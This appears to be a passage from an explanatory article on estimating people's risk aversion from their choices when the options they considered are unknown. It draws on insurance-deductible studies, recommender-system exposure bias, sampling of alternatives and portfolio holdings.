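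Jonnavittula and Losey tested their approach with ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls made difficult. The robot compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as ones that needed fewer joystick commands. It inferred the students' aims more accurately than a robot programmed to assume they could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it. This result may not carry over directly to investors, whose difficulty is noticing good options rather than carrying them out. For an investor, the set of options considered might contain only the order placed, doing nothing and repeating last month's order.

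The learner can't make the considered set arbitrarily small, though. If the set contains only the chosen option, every γ fits. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) makes the same point about theories of limited attention. If a theory allows any considered set, we can explain all of someone's choices by assuming they noticed only the option they chose each time, whatever their preferences.

Waiting for the user's choices to reveal every option they considered is slow, because people rarely choose options they dislike. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable person with two possible demonstrations, one good and one bad, has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the bad one even once in 50 attempts.

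### What happens over many choices

Omissions do less harm under the softmax rule, because the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the list. If the man with γ = 1.5 is three times as likely to take the $50 as the original gamble, he remains so when he also considers the milder gamble. A learner can therefore leave the milder gamble out and still learn from how often the man picks each of the other two.

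Adding options that people never saw has no such protection. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. They set the strength of people's preference for one feature at 2, then estimated it as if everyone had all five options. The estimate fell to about 1.5 when 30 per cent of people were missing one option, and to about 0.9 when the same share had only two options. People seem less responsive to the feature than they are because good options they never had are counted as options they turned down.

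The damage can be greater for risk aversion. Suppose the man with γ = 1.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2 per dollar sees the same screen hundreds of times and always overlooks the milder gamble. He takes the $50 about 75 per cent of the time and the original gamble otherwise. If the learner counts the milder gamble as considered but knows his sensitivity, its best estimate of γ is fairly close, at about 1.35. If it also has to estimate his sensitivity, the fit keeps improving as γ rises without limit, while the estimated sensitivity falls to about 0.06. The learner attributes his never choosing the milder gamble to extreme caution, and his frequent risky choices to carelessness. If the learner left out the milder gamble, it couldn't separate γ from the sensitivity using this one pair, but the true values would remain among those that fit best.

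Leaving options out is harmless only if the omissions don't depend on what the person chose. Suppose an app saves only the chosen option and the safest option on the screen. When the man takes the original gamble, the app saves the gamble and the $50. When he takes the $50, it saves only the $50. Every saved comparison between the two then shows him gambling, even if he usually takes the $50.

Crawford and colleagues originally missed this condition and wrote that any part of the true set would do. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, pointed out that this is generally false. *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* added the requirement that the learner must end up with the same set whichever of its members the person chose. It is also enough to meet a looser condition, that the saved set was equally likely whichever of its members the person chose.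 This holds if the learner keeps the chosen option plus a fixed number of rejected ones picked at random. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) shows that a person's past choices can also be used in place of the considered set if the person's choice probabilities stay the same from one occasion to the next.

The correction also includes results from real purchases of chocolate. When the researchers assumed that shoppers considered every product, the average price coefficient was −1.74. When they included only products the shopper had bought before, it was −0.78, so shoppers seemed less than half as sensitive to price. Assuming too large a set made people look more responsive here, but less responsive in the simulations. A learner therefore can't correct for the error by always adjusting its estimate in the same direction. Estimates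 of risk aversion can also move either way. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) finds that ignoring unconsidered options raises the estimate by more than 40 per cent for households that maximise expected utility, but lowers it by about a third for households that weight probabilities instead.

### Leaving the question open

Improving a guess about the considered options may be worthwhile even if the guess remains imperfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found in experiments that the inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the model of human behaviour came closer to people's real behaviour. The paper also proves that even a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a contrived case that is unlikely to arise in practice.

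A learner can also avoid guessing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a similar problem in which people overlook features rather than options. Someone teaching a robot to carry a mug may attend to the laptop on the table and forget about keeping the mug away from people. The robot stays uncertain about whether distance from people matters, rather than inferring that it doesn't. It then shows the person two paths that differ in that feature and asks which is better, with a note on what to look at. In simulations with few questions, staying uncertain improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. In a study with real users, both the initial uncertainty and the notes helped.

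The same approach would work for the man who took the sure $50. The learner could record that his γ is at least 1, treat the milder gamble as undecided and ask him to choose between it and the $50. If he answers without error, his choice will show whether his γ is between 1 and 2.5 or above 2.5.

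## Estimating risk aversion when the considered options are unknown

Economists working from an insurer's old records can't ask customers which options they noticed, as an agent can ask its user, so they have developed ways to estimate risk aversion without knowing what each customer considered. Most of this work uses deductibles, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves. A lower deductible raises the premium but reduces what the customer pays if they make a claim, so choosing a deductible means choosing among gambles.

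### The deductible puzzle

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan and colleagues studied 111,890 households that first bought car insurance from a large US company between 1998 and 2007. For collision damage, the company offered five deductibles:

| Deductible | Share of households choosing it |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1.1% |
| $200 | 15.2% |
| $250 | 13.7% |
| $500 | 65.4% |
| $1,000 | 4.6% |

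The average household had an 8.8 per cent chance of a claim each year. Lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 cost an average of $65 and reduced expected payments by $22. Raising it from $500 to $1,000 saved $49 and added $44 to expected payments. At these averages, a risk-neutral household would choose the $1,000 deductible, but fewer than one household in twenty did.

These studies use a different utility function from the one with γ:

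u(y) = (1 − e^(−νy)) / ν

Here ν is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Someone with a given ν values a gamble over dollars the same way no matter how rich they are, so the researchers don't need to know anyone's wealth. Multiplying ν by a person's wealth gives their relative risk aversion, which γ measures.

Earlier studies usually assumed that customers considered every deductible, and they tended to find very high risk aversion. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2007 study of Israeli car insurance estimated an average ν of 0.0031. Someone with this ν would pay $367 to insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is $100. They would also refuse any coin flip that could lose them $224, however large the prize. The economist Matthew Rabin had objected to expected utility in 2000 because it can imply choices like these.

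Many economists responded by looking for a better theory of how people evaluate gambles, but Barseghyan and colleagues questioned whether people consider every available option. Sales agents may have quoted only some of the five deductibles. Households may also have ignored the highest deductibles if they had little cash, or the lowest if they were on tight budgets.

### Assuming only a minimum number of options

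Their method assumes that every household considered at least a certain number of options. It doesn't assume anything about which ones, and the set a household considered can depend on its risk aversion in any way.

To see how this works, take just the $1,000, $500 and $250 deductibles, at the average prices and claim rate above, and assume that every household considered at least two of them. A household that considered its favourite takes it. A household that missed its favourite must have considered the other two, so it takes its second favourite. No household takes its least favourite. Each pair of deductibles has a single cutoff for ν, which gives four cases:

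| ν | Order of preference | What the household might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00016 | $1,000, $500, $250 | $1,000 or $500 |
| 0.00016 to 0.00097 | $500, $1,000, $250 | $500 or $1,000 |
| 0.00097 to 0.0034 | $500, $250, $1,000 | $500 or $250 |
| Above 0.0034 | $250, $500, $1,000 | $250 or $500 |

If a household chooses the $250 deductible, its ν must be at least 0.00097. This lower bound would rise to 0.0034 if households considered every deductible, but the household may not have considered the $500 one. Choosing the $500 deductible tells us nothing about ν.

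Now suppose 5 per cent of households choose $1,000, 80 per cent choose $500 and 15 per cent choose $250. The table implies two inequalities:

share choosing $1,000 ≤ share of households with ν below 0.00097

share choosing $250 ≤ share of households with ν above 0.00097

Economists call these moment inequalities because they compare averages in the data with probabilities from the model. Together they imply that between 15 and 95 per cent of households have a ν above 0.00097. The average ν could therefore be as low as 0.15 × 0.00097, or about 0.00015. If every household considered every option, the average would have to be at least 0.00064.

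Adding households that face the same prices wouldn't narrow this range, but adding households that face different prices can. Suppose another group's prices move the cutoff between $250 and $1,000 to 0.002, and 10 per cent of the group still choose $250. If risk aversion is similar in both groups, at least 10 per cent of households have a ν above 0.002. The researchers try many possible distributions of ν and keep every one that satisfies all the inequalities. They prove that these are exactly the distributions that are compatible with the data under some pattern of consideration. This is called partial identification because the data narrow the set of possible distributions without identifying a single one.

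### What the minimum-size method found

For the real data, Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles, the highest minimum the data allowed. A household might therefore choose any of its three favourites. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average ν ran from 0.00105 to 0.00347. To insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, a person at the low end would pay $62 more than the average loss, and a person at the high end would pay $307 more.

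For the household at the 25th percentile of risk aversion, the extra payment could be anything from less than half a cent to $78. At least a quarter of households could therefore be effectively risk neutral, though the data don't prove that any are.

At the low end of the range, the puzzle is less severe because expected utility can explain the choices with about a third of the average risk aversion that Cohen and Einav found. The puzzle remains, though, because someone with a ν of 0.00105 would still refuse any coin flip that could lose them $661, however much they could win.

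The researchers also estimated how many options households considered, which required the further assumption that this number doesn't depend on risk aversion. At most 24 per cent of households could have considered all five deductibles, so the choices of the rest can be explained only if they considered fewer. At least 11 per cent must have considered only three.

Much of the evidence comes from households that chose the $200 deductible. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 costs the same as lowering it from $200 to $100, but the second reduction adds twice as much cover. Anyone who thinks the first reduction is worth its price should want the second too, so almost nobody should choose $200. Yet more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. Their choice could still be sensible if they did not consider whichever of those two deductibles was better for them.

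Prices provide more evidence. If households consider every option, those that face higher prices and have lower claim risks should choose high deductibles more often. When the researchers compared groups that differed in both ways, the group with higher prices and lower risks chose high deductibles less often in 3 per cent of comparisons.

The estimates are robust to only a limited amount of random error in people's choices. The researchers tested this by adding noise to the dollar value of each deductible. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average ν barely changed. At 50 per cent, they could no longer rule out that every household was risk neutral.

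### Estimating attention and risk aversion together

In *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, Barseghyan and colleagues make stronger assumptions and get a single estimate instead of a range. Their main model gives each option j a probability φⱼ of being considered, independently of the others, and assumes that at least one option is always considered. A household takes an option if it considers it and misses everything it likes better:

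P(j | ν) = φⱼ × Π (1 − φₖ)

The product runs over every option k that the household prefers to j. Suppose φ is 1 for the $1,000 deductible, 0.92 for $500 and 0.3 for $250. Using the preference orders from the earlier table, the choice probabilities are:

| ν | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The more cautious household likes $250 best but will usually choose $500, because it usually doesn't consider $250.

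At any one price, an option that people rarely notice looks much like one they rarely want, but price changes can separate the two. Suppose everyone considers the $500 deductible but some households overlook the $1,000 one. As the $500 deductible gets more expensive, more households prefer the $1,000 one, until all of them do. If the share choosing $1,000 levels off at 80 per cent, the other 20 per cent must have overlooked it. If 40 per cent choose $1,000 at a lower price for the $500 deductible, half of all households must prefer $1,000 at that price (0.4 / 0.8), since only 80 per cent notice it. The median ν therefore equals the cutoff at that price.

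Besides single cutoffs, this argument requires prices to vary independently of risk aversion, and to vary enough for the cutoff to cover the whole range of ν. Attention to each option must also be independent of both risk aversion and price.

Prices varied widely, with the premium for a $500 collision deductible ranging from $53 at the 1st percentile to $565 at the 99th. They may not have been independent of risk aversion, because the insurer based them on household characteristics that might be related to it. The estimates changed little when the researchers let risk aversion vary with demographics, which is somewhat reassuring.

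The assumption about attention is harder to check. The paper shows that the method still works if attention varies with risk aversion in certain simple ways, such as a jump at one value of ν. If the relationship can take any form, even the two-option argument fails. It would help if each option's price varied separately, but this insurer calculated all of a household's collision prices from one base price.

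The researchers applied the model to 7,736 households that bought car and home insurance between 2003 and 2007. For collision cover, they estimated that households always considered the $1,000 deductible, considered the $500 one 92 per cent of the time, and considered lower ones much less often. If households had considered every deductible, $250 would have been the most common choice.

The average ν was 0.0037, which indicates strong risk aversion. Someone with this value would pay $431 to insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. When the researchers assumed almost full consideration, the average fell to 0.0025 and the payment to $300. Full consideration treats every household that bought a high deductible as having rejected the low ones, which makes households look less risk averse than they are.

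In another version of the model, more risk-averse households consider the lower deductibles more often. Risk-neutral households considered these deductibles 15 per cent less often than extremely risk-averse ones.

### Comparing the attention model with mixed logit

The usual alternative is a mixed logit model, which lets ν differ between households and adds softmax noise to expected utility. It assumes that households consider every option, and it can make very cautious households look almost indifferent between them.

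The $200 deductible is also a problem for mixed logit. At any level of risk aversion, either $100 or $250 is better than $200, and softmax always gives a better option a higher probability. The model therefore can't predict that more people choose $200 than choose $100 and $250 combined. A standard model-comparison test rejected mixed logit in favour of the attention model at the 1 per cent level.

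The researchers also modelled choices across collision, home and comprehensive insurance together (comprehensive covers theft, fire and other damage to a car). There were 120 combinations of deductibles, and the model predicted the share of people choosing each one to within 0.38 percentage points. This close fit is limited evidence for the model, because each combination had its own attention probability, which the model set to zero for the 43 combinations that nobody chose. The collision results are more convincing, because the model had only seven parameters and still closely matched the choices of groups with quite different prices and claim risks.

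### Why the estimates of risk aversion differ

| Data | Assumption about consideration | Average ν | Payment above the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111,890 US households | At least three of five options | 0.00105 to 0.00347 | $62 to $307 |
| 111,890 US households | Separate attention probability for each option | About 0.0026 | About $214 |
| 7,736 US households | Separate attention probability for each option | 0.0037 | $331 |
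| 7,736 US households | Almost full consideration | 0.0025 | $200 |
| Cohen and Einav's Israeli drivers | Full consideration | 0.0031 | $267 |

*Payments are for insurance against a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000.*

The two methods conflict less than their headline results suggest. The low figure of 0.00105 is the bottom of a range, and when Barseghyan and colleagues used separate attention probabilities on the larger dataset, the average they got was well inside it. The 0.0037 from the smaller dataset is slightly above the top of the range, but it comes from a different sample of households.

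The remaining disagreement is about which deductibles people overlook. At the low end of the range, many households that chose $500 would have preferred $1,000 but didn't consider it. In the attention model, every household considered $1,000, and many that chose $500 would have preferred $250 but overlooked it. Whether choosing $500 is evidence of willingness to take risk or of caution therefore depends on which deductible households are assumed to have overlooked.

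The minimum-size method allows both explanations. The attention model can distinguish between them only because it restricts how attention relates to risk aversion. If households that care little about risk also tend to ignore the $1,000 deductible, perhaps because they couldn't pay $1,000 after an accident, the attention model could overestimate their risk aversion. Without direct evidence of what customers considered, the range is the safer conclusion.

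### Caution about money and caution about probabilities

People may also buy low deductibles because they give too much weight to small chances of a loss. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* allows for both households that maximise expected utility and households that have a linear utility function but weight probabilities, as in Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory. It analyses the same 7,736 households' collision and comprehensive choices together. Almost none chose a higher deductible for comprehensive than for collision, so the model assumes that households consider pairs of deductibles rather than each deductible separately.

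With limited consideration, an estimated 46 per cent of households maximised expected utility, compared with 20 per cent under full consideration. Ignoring inattention changes how many households each theory seems to describe, as well as how cautious each type appears. Across both types, households would pay an estimated average of $82 above the average loss to insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing $500 under limited consideration, but $73 under full consideration, so ignoring inattention again made them look less cautious.

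The researchers then estimated that households would gain about $30 on average from considering every pair, or 12.7 per cent of the average price of the cheapest pair. This estimate treats the probability weights as part of what people want. If the weights are instead mistaken beliefs about the chance of an accident, the gain is about $18. The purchases can't show which interpretation is right, because someone who knows the true chance and gives it extra weight buys the same insurance as someone who overestimates it.

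Offering households fewer options can also help them. The paper simulates merging the two kinds of cover into one policy with a single deductible. If households then considered every deductible, they would gain about $52 on average, more than if they considered every deductible under separate policies. In the estimated model, people overweight two separate 5 per cent risks more than one 10 per cent risk, so merging the policies reduces the distortion. If households' attention stayed low, the merger would leave them between $3 and $19 worse off, depending on whether the probability weights count as preferences.

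In other markets, economists can use separate price changes to detect inattention. If people consider every product, and some standard assumptions hold, a $1 rise in the price of product A increases demand for B by as much as a $1 rise in the price of B increases demand for A. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl use departures from this symmetry to estimate attention. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) examines whether economists who know the underlying choice probabilities can work out how gains and losses are spread across people without identifying what each person considered.

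### Applying the methods to one user

The basic logic of the minimum-size method works for one person, even though an agent with a single user has no population shares to compare with a model. If the user considered at least two of the three deductibles and chose $250, their ν is at least 0.00097. If prices later move the cutoff between $250 and $1,000 to 0.003 and the user chooses $1,000, their ν is at most 0.003, as long as it hasn't changed and they made no mistake. The agent can combine these bounds without a distribution of ν or a model of attention.

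The bounds quickly become useless as the list of options grows. Someone who considers at least two of 1,000 funds might choose any fund except their least favourite. In Barseghyan and colleagues' simulations with 101 deductibles, assuming people considered at least 90 gave a much narrower range for risk aversion than assuming they considered at least 10. The agent therefore needs a short list of options the user probably considered, such as those they opened or had chosen before.

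The attention model is harder to apply to one person. It relies on many households facing very different prices, whereas one person sees few prices and may overlook the same option every time. Many of that person's decisions may also not be active choices. Both US datasets include only households' first purchases, partly because people often renew a policy without reconsidering the deductible, so ten years of one person's insurance records might contain only one informative choice.

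The agent can still use results from a population as a starting point. Suppose a user's ν is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.004, and the user chooses the $500 deductible. An agent that assumes full consideration would conclude that ν is 0.002, because a user with a ν of 0.004 would have chosen $250. But under the attention probabilities from the earlier example, a user with a ν of 0.002 chooses $500 with probability 0.92, and a user with a ν of 0.004 does so with probability 0.64. The probability that ν is 0.002 therefore rises only to 59 per cent. If the user chooses $250 instead, the probability that ν is 0.004 rises to 93 per cent, because a user with a ν of 0.002 would almost never choose that deductible.

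Insurance estimates are a poor starting point for an investing agent, though. For someone with $50,000, even the lowest average in the range, 0.00105, corresponds to a γ of about 52. If stocks return 4 per cent more than the safe account with a volatility of 20 per cent, the share rule gives a stock holding of less than 2 per cent of that person's savings.

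## Keeping the rejected options in trading and shopping records

The insurer in the deductible studies knew which deductibles it sold but had no record of which ones each household considered. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that such gaps can have two causes. A company may fail to record options it could have recorded, as when its sales agents quote only some of them, or the options a person considered may exist only in that person's mind. An app that keeps better records can remove the first cause, but it can only collect clues about the second.

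### What a useful record contains

In the earlier laptop example, a woman who pays $60 for a full warranty instead of going without one has a γ of at least 1.4. The shop may also have sold a half-cover warranty for $28, which would have paid $250 towards the $500 repair. If she considered that warranty and turned it down, her γ is at least about 4, but her receipt would be the same.

A fuller record of the same purchase might look like this:

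| Field | Entry | Why the learner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 19:42 | To look up prices and her balance at that moment |
| Available options | No warranty, half cover at $28, full cover at $60 | Each one is a possible rejection |
| Payoffs | 10% chance of a $500 repair, $2,000 left to spend | To calculate expected utilities |
| On the screen | No warranty, full cover, a link to "more options" | Half cover was one click away |
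| Opened | Terms of the full cover | She didn't follow the link |
| Action | Bought full cover | The choice itself |

A learner with this record can conclude that her γ is at least 1.4 and treat the half cover as undecided. The record should also include what the shop told her about the risk of failure, because the calculation assumes she knew that risk.

The record should also include decisions to do nothing. If she had read the terms of the full cover and left without a warranty, her γ would be at most 1.4, but a list of transactions would not show that decision. An investing app should likewise distinguish a customer who opens the trading page and closes it again from one who doesn't open the app that day, because the second customer hasn't necessarily turned anything down.

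Records also need to link each choice to the screen on which the person made it. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2023) reviews 43 papers on systems that learn from impressions, the lists of items shown on users' screens, as well as from clicks and purchases. Of the 14 public datasets in the review's main table, only four link each click or purchase to the list it came from. In the other ten, a researcher can tell that someone saw a coat and bought a jacket, but not whether the two appeared in the same list.

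One of the four is from the online marketplace FINN.no. It covers 2.3 million users, 347 million displayed items and 28 million clicks, but it has no dates or times, so a researcher couldn't match the choices to a user's finances or to changing prices. The public datasets come mostly from news sites, video services, online shops and advertising, so they provide poor evidence about financial risk.

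### Clues about what someone considered

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Item on the screen | The app offered it at that moment | Whether the person saw it |
| Search | The person wanted something of that kind | Which results they read |
| Product page opened | They came across the item | Whether they compared it with what they bought |
| Abandoned basket | They came close to buying | Whether the price, the delivery date or a phone call stopped them |
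| Cancelled order | They chose the item and changed their mind | What they learned in between |
| Watchlist | They knew about the item | Whether they ever meant to buy it |
| Out of stock | They couldn't have bought it | Whether they would have |

Items that were displayed but not chosen are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to misread. Pérez Maurera and colleagues found no strong evidence that users dislike the items they ignore, although most of the papers they reviewed assume this. Someone may ignore a good item because they already own it, because something better is next to it, or because they never noticed it. An app can record whether an item was visible on the screen and for how long. This rules out items the user never scrolled to, but users can also fail to notice an item that was visible.

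Search filters need separate treatment. An investor who limits a search to the two lowest risk ratings never sees the riskier funds, but he has still rejected them as a group. The filter may be better evidence of his risk attitude than the fund he finally picks. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* makes the related point that the options people say they considered in surveys partly reflect what they like, so a model that treats consideration and preference as two separate steps can be wrong.

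Opening a product page is better evidence of attention, but people may open it after they have largely decided. In the 80-investor study, He and colleagues found that when participants researched a security more than before, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to trade it the next day. Their checks didn't support the idea that the research caused the trades, and they suggest it may be a sign of a growing intention to invest. A record of someone reading about one fund and then buying it therefore doesn't show that they compared it with others. People also find investments outside the app, and the study's candidate list included something the person bought on only 73 per cent of buying days.

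Orders that never went through can be very informative. If a man offers to buy a stock at $40, the price stays at $42 and he doesn't raise his offer, he has shown that he would buy at $40 but probably not at $42. A cancelled order is harder to interpret, because he may have cancelled it after bad news about the company, which would change his beliefs rather than his risk attitude.

The learner can use stock-out records to decide which options to remove from the set a person chose from. If a low-risk fund closes to new investors for a month, a man who buys a riskier fund that month hasn't rejected the safer one. *A Comparative Empirical Study of Discrete Choice Models in Retail Operations* describes demand as particularly difficult to estimate when availability changes over time and customers switch to whatever is left.

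### Sampling from thousands of options

Even if an investor weighed every stock on the market, the softmax rule would need thousands of terms in the denominator for each choice. In 1978 Daniel McFadden showed that a learner can instead use a small sample of the options, as long as the sample includes the chosen option and the learner corrects for how it drew the sample.

Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, explain the correction with Bayes' rule. Write D for the sample and π(D | j) for the probability of drawing D if the person had chosen option j. Given D, the probability that the chosen option is i is proportional to the softmax probability of i multiplied by π(D | i). The long denominator of the softmax rule is the same for every option, so it cancels out, leaving

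P(i | D) = π(D | i) exp(λVᵢ) / Σ π(D | j) exp(λVⱼ)

The sum now runs only over the options in D. The correction is equivalent to adding ln π(D | j) to each option's value λVⱼ.

If the learner keeps the chosen option and nine others drawn at random, π(D | j) is the same for every option in the sample, so the correction disappears. McFadden called this property uniform conditioning. Other sampling methods need the correction, and omitting it can distort an estimate of risk aversion.

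For example, an app might sell 900 stock funds and 100 bond funds. So that every comparison includes both kinds, the learner pairs each chosen fund with one drawn at random from the other kind. Each bond fund has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn if the user chose a stock fund, and each stock fund has a 1 in 900 chance if the user chose a bond fund. The correction therefore gives the stock fund in each pair nine times the weight of the bond fund.

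A user who likes all 1,000 funds equally and picks at random will choose a stock fund 90 per cent of the time, because 900 of the funds are stock funds. The learner predicts this rate if it applies the correction. Otherwise it predicts an even split, and the frequent stock choices lead it to greatly overestimate how much the user likes risk.

Dekker and Bansal cite advice to sample at least an eighth of the options and preferably a quarter, which for 5,000 stocks means 625 or 1,250, but they also cite good results with samples of about 5 per cent. The sample can be smaller if it concentrates on options the person is likely to choose, such as funds about as risky as the ones they own. But Dekker and Bansal show that uniform conditioning is enough to minimise the information a Bayesian learner can expect to lose through sampling, and other methods don't guarantee this. An agent with only a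 few dozen choices from its user may therefore do better with a simple random sample, even though the user would never want most of the funds in it.

McFadden's original result holds only for the softmax rule, which assumes that the random parts of the options' values are independent of each other. Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out that this assumption easily fails on long lists, such as those with several houses in the same neighbourhood. Ten funds that track the same share index would have the same problem. Models that pool people with different tastes need a further correction, although Dekker and Bansal show that Bayesian methods can avoid it by estimating each person's preferences directly.

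A more serious limitation for an agent is that sampling reduces the computation but still assumes that the user considered the whole list. *Consistent estimation in logit models* reports a simulation of 1,000 people who each considered ten options out of 100, and estimates how much they cared about one feature relative to another. Assuming that they considered all 100 options made the estimate 32 per cent too high on average, and a random sample from the 100 would not have fixed this. Using the ten options each person had actually considered brought the error under 1 per cent.

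When the options' features stayed fixed, using five past choices in place of the considered set reduced the average error to 4.6 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the features changed from one choice to the next, the estimate was 13 per cent too low with five past choices and 1 per cent too low with 40. After 40 choices, three quarters of the simulated people had chosen each of their ten options at least once. Stock prices change constantly, so a trading agent faces the harder case of changing features, and few investors buy every stock they follow.

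### Exposure bias

A learner trained only on transactions can mistake what an app promotes for what its user prefers, a distortion called exposure bias. Suppose an app shows a man high-risk funds 300 times and low-risk funds 100 times, and he buys 30 high-risk funds and 20 low-risk ones. He buys 20 per cent of the low-risk funds he is shown and only 10 per cent of the high-risk ones. His transactions alone would still suggest a taste for risk, because they include more high-risk purchases than low-risk ones.

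Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024) measured it with real people in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*. Each participant in their online study made 40 choices from lists of four educational courses. The researchers then built pairs of datasets that differed only in how they had displayed a few of the courses, trained recommender systems on both datasets in each pair, and compared where the systems ranked those courses for other people.

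In one pair, some courses appeared 3.2 times as often as they otherwise would have. Many recommender systems learn only from what people chose and treat randomly drawn items as rejections. All but one of those tested ranked the over-displayed courses too high, by up to 17 places out of 50, and the exception recommended courses little better than chance. Two methods designed to correct exposure bias reduced the bias by about a third. Models that used the courses people had seen and passed over had almost no bias.

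In another pair, the courses appeared beside either popular or unpopular alternatives. The systems without recorded rejections were off by 8 to 10 places. This time, knowing that someone had seen a course and not picked it wasn't enough. A model that treated every displayed course as a separate yes or no was still biased. Only models that compared each chosen course with the others on the same list avoided the problem. The same problem arises with the man who takes a gamble because his only alternative is riskier. This is a strong reason to store whole lists rather than count how often each item appeared.

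The study found no significant differences among the models that used whole lists, so it gives no reason to prefer the standard softmax rule to the alternatives. An app may also get worse results than the study did. Participants chose from four courses at a time and had probably looked at all of them, but a shopper who scrolls through 60 products has not looked at every one.

### How much recorded rejections improve predictions

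In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) simulated 500 users who chose repeatedly from random lists of four items. They trained several models on these choices and tested whether each could predict new ones, which guessing would get right 25 per cent of the time.

| Random part of the users' choices | Random items as rejections | Recorded rejections, one by one | Recorded rejections, whole lists |
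|---|---|---|---|
| The kind softmax assumes | 45.1% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Exponential | 51.0% | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| Mixture of two bell curves | 48.2% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

*Share of new choices that each model predicted correctly.*

Recording the real rejections added about 3 percentage points. Knowing which items had appeared together added almost nothing, because every item was equally likely to appear with any other. In the courses study, the benefit of whole lists came from lists that were not random, and lists in a real app are seldom random.

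Even a complete record doesn't show how people choose, though. In an example from Krause and Oosterhuis, someone picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, then a third option is added and takes about a quarter of the choices. Under softmax, the shares of A and B shrink in the same proportion, to 66.5 and 9.0 per cent. Under a rival model, B loses proportionally more, and the shares become 70.2 and 5.3 per cent. When simulated users followed the rival model, softmax predicted their choices as accurately as the correct model did, but its probabilities over the full range of items were much further from the truth. This hardly matters for a recommender that only has to rank items, but a learner that infers γ from choice probabilities could get the wrong value.

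Adding displays to the data may improve recommendations but can worsen performance on measures other than accuracy, as Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in *Incorporating Impressions to Graph-Based Recommenders*. Some tests are easier than they look. In a 2019 competition with data from the travel site Trivago, entrants received the short list each user had seen, which already contained the answer, so a high score showed only that a system could reorder that list.

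None of these experiments estimated risk aversion. They show that recorded rejections improve predictions a little and can remove a large bias, but they don't show how much the rejections would improve an estimate of γ.

Developers of language models can likewise train a model to imitate only the answers that people preferred, a form of behavioural cloning, or train it on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method from 2023, uses the softmax rule for two options to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If both answers are polite and only one is correct, a model that imitates the chosen answer learns politeness and correctness together, while training on the pair specifically favours correctness. The developers also have an advantage over a shopping app, because the people who compare the answers have normally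 been asked to read both.

### Storage, privacy and steering

Records of displayed options take up far more space than records of purchases. In the public datasets that Pérez Maurera and colleagues describe, a median of about 19 items were displayed for each one that a user clicked or bought, and in one advertising dataset it was 143. A trading app can save space by storing market prices once for all its customers and separately storing only what each customer's screen showed. It can also keep a random sample of the rejected options, provided that it records how it drew the sample.

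The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A record of what someone looked at and didn't buy can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or money trouble that their purchases don't. Pérez Maurera and colleagues warn that publishing such data requires stronger anonymisation than usual. An agent could limit the risk by keeping the record on the user's device, or by deleting the details and storing only the conclusion, such as "γ is at least 1.4". But without the details, it can't redo the calculation if it later finds out that the woman never saw the half-cover warranty, or that its formula for utility was wrong.

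The app also influences the choices it records. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi, in *Towards the Evaluation of Recommender Systems with Impressions*, note that a display can combine a recommender's output with search results and business rules. The record should therefore include each option's position and any highlighting or default setting, so that the learner doesn't mistake their effects for the person's attitude to risk.

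An agent that chooses which options to display can also limit what it learns. Suppose it believes that a man is cautious, so it offers him only a sure $50 and a gamble with equal chances of $70 or $40. He takes the gamble every time, which shows that his γ is at most about 2.5. He might also take a gamble between $100 and $25, but the agent never offers it. His choices will seem to confirm that he likes mild risks if the agent counts only what he takes, but if it records every option it showed him, it can at least tell that it has no lower bound on γ.

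The remedy is to show some options that the agent wouldn't have picked. In two of the public datasets, both from a Yahoo news service, a program chose the articles at random, which makes the data useful for testing other recommenders. An investing agent could add one randomly drawn fund to each list it shows. This takes a little of the user's attention, but costs them no money unless they decide to buy the fund.

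## Inferring risk aversion from portfolio holdings

A learner can use a person's balance and the market prices to work out which other portfolios he could have held, so it can learn from his portfolio without a stored list of rejected options. For example, a man who keeps 60 per cent of his savings in a stock fund and the rest in a safe account could have held 59 per cent in stocks, or 61, or any other share he could afford.

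Each mix gives an inequality on γ. Suppose he expects stocks to return 5 per cent a year more than the safe account (μ), with a volatility of 18 per cent (σ), and values a stock share of w at wμ − γw²σ²/2. If he prefers 60 per cent to 50, his γ is at most 2.8. If he also prefers it to 70, his γ is at least 2.4. Comparing 60 per cent with 59 and 61 narrows the range to between 2.55 and 2.59. As the steps shrink, the two bounds meet at about 2.6, the value we got earlier by solving the share rule for γ:

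γ = μ / (wσ²)

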